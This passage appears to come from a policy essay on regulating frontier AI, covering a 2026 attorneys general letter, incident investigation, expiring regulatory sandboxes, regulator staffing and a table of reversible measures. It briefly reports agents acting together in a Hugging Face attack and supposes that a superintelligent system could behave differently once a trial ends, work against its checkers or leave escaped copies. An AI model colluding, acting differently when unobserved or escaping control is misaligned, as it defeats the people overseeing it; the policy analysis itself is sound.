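The attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa have also asked Congress to act, in a letter of 23 September 2026 to the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate. They wrote that the companies could perhaps prevent these harms themselves, but that "their incentives make it unlikely" that the companies would act fast or well enough. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

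*Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, summarises what a federal law must contain according to the letter. Experts should oversee safety testing for the federal government, and government investigators should examine incidents and publish their findings. People who are not under pressure to make a profit should make the critical safety decisions. Countries should cooperate to pace AI development and to "prevent the development of harmful superintelligence". Congress should leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal law.

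Investigation is probably the most practical of these demands. According to the letter, OpenAI first described the Hugging Face attack as the work of a few agents with a narrow testing goal, and outside researchers had to establish how many agents had worked together. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, is a good model. It cannot fine anyone, and courts may not use its reports as evidence in damages suits, so airlines have less reason to hide information from it.

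The demand about superintelligence is the vaguest, since the summary does not define "harmful" or specify who would judge what is harmful. The demand to protect state laws will cause the most trouble, because developers would much prefer one national rule. A compromise is possible, since California and Illinois already let a developer satisfy state reporting rules by following a federal law that is at least as strict, once officials have approved it. A federal minimum would fit with that arrangement, but a federal maximum would limit the rules to what Congress knew when it voted.

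The subject is less partisan than most. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had demanded in a letter that OpenAI halt some of its riskier hacking tests. Forty attorneys general have now signed at least one of the two letters, and only Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond signed both. The Trump administration has so far rejected federal regulation.

### Trials that end on a fixed date

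Regulators can also learn about AI systems by letting a few companies use them under supervision. These arrangements, called regulatory sandboxes, began in British finance in 2016. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI, on terms that seem sensible. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith avoids regulatory fines but still has to compensate anyone it injures. Officials can stop a test if they find a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

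The expiry date matters as much as the supervision. When permission ends automatically, someone has to make the case for continuing the trial, and officials do not need the resolve to end it. Expiry dates tend to get pushed back. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a two-year trial of legal services from firms that are not law firms, and a year later it extended the trial to seven years. Extending a trial also gets easier as more businesses depend on it, so the number of participants needs a limit too. Delaware's planned trial of AI-run companies has end dates, but the June draft does not limit the number of participants.

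A small successful trial is weak evidence that an AI system will avoid rare disasters. If the system completes 1,000 deals without a serious failure, a regulator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 deals without a failure. These calculations also assume that the system behaves the same way after the trial as during it, and a superintelligent system could choose not to. Each new model would need its own trial, and developers release several a year.

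### Staff and tools

All of these measures depend on officials who can understand the reports they receive. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires, and in Illinois they go to the Emergency Management Agency. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

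Regulators could fund engineers by charging developers. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the running costs of oversight, and if ten developers split the cost of 50 engineers at $400,000 each, each developer would pay $2 million. Public pay scales are more likely to be the obstacle than funding, since American federal salaries mostly stop at around $200,000 and frontier developers pay far more. Governments can get round this with short contracts or outside panels. The EU has a scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, and the Commission's AI Office followed the panel's advice when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators could also work on site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant, and there are far fewer frontier developers than plants.

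If AI systems keep improving, human experts alone will not be enough, and regulators will need AI to read logs, test models and search draft rules for loopholes. They will have to get it from the companies they regulate. An agency could run its copy of a model on government computers, so that the supplier could not alter it or see what the agency was looking for, and could compare its answers with those of rival models. It could also use an older, weaker model that its staff have studied for years, which would miss more but be less likely to be working against them. If the agency had to check a superintelligent system, however, any model it could trust would be too weak for the job.

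This capacity takes years to build. An agency that starts hiring only after a trigger has fired will still be learning the subject when it most needs the expertise, so it makes sense to fund the capacity early, even if the rules the agency enforces stay dormant.

### Choosing measures that can be undone

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty quickly, with little lost beyond the paperwork. Permission to run a company with no human manager, or property rights for an AI system, would be much harder to withdraw once businesses had planned around them. A freeze on development lies in between. A judge can lift it at any time, but by then research teams may have dispersed and foreign rivals may have caught up.

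| Measure | Useful now | Useful only with superintelligence | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability triggers | Partly: they spare small firms the heavier duties | Bans or pauses that begin at a very high level of ability | No, but companies will invest according to where the line is |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Yes | No | No |
| Audits | Yes, from 2028 in Illinois | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
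| Registration and records | Yes, for finding whom to sue | Tracing copies that have escaped | No |
| Power to suspend a model | Yes, for faulty models on sale | Extending it to systems that a developer keeps for itself | The power is easy to repeal, but gets harder to use as more services depend on one model |
| Fallback plans for essential services | Yes, for ordinary outages | No | No |
| Trials with an expiry date | Yes | No | Increasingly, as participants multiply |
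| Regulators' staff and AI tools | Yes | Checkers able to keep up with a superintelligent system | No: quick to lose and slow to rebuild |
| Freeze on more capable models | Doubtful: it would also block safer ones | Yes, this is its main purpose | Partly: a judge can lift the order but cannot restore lost time |
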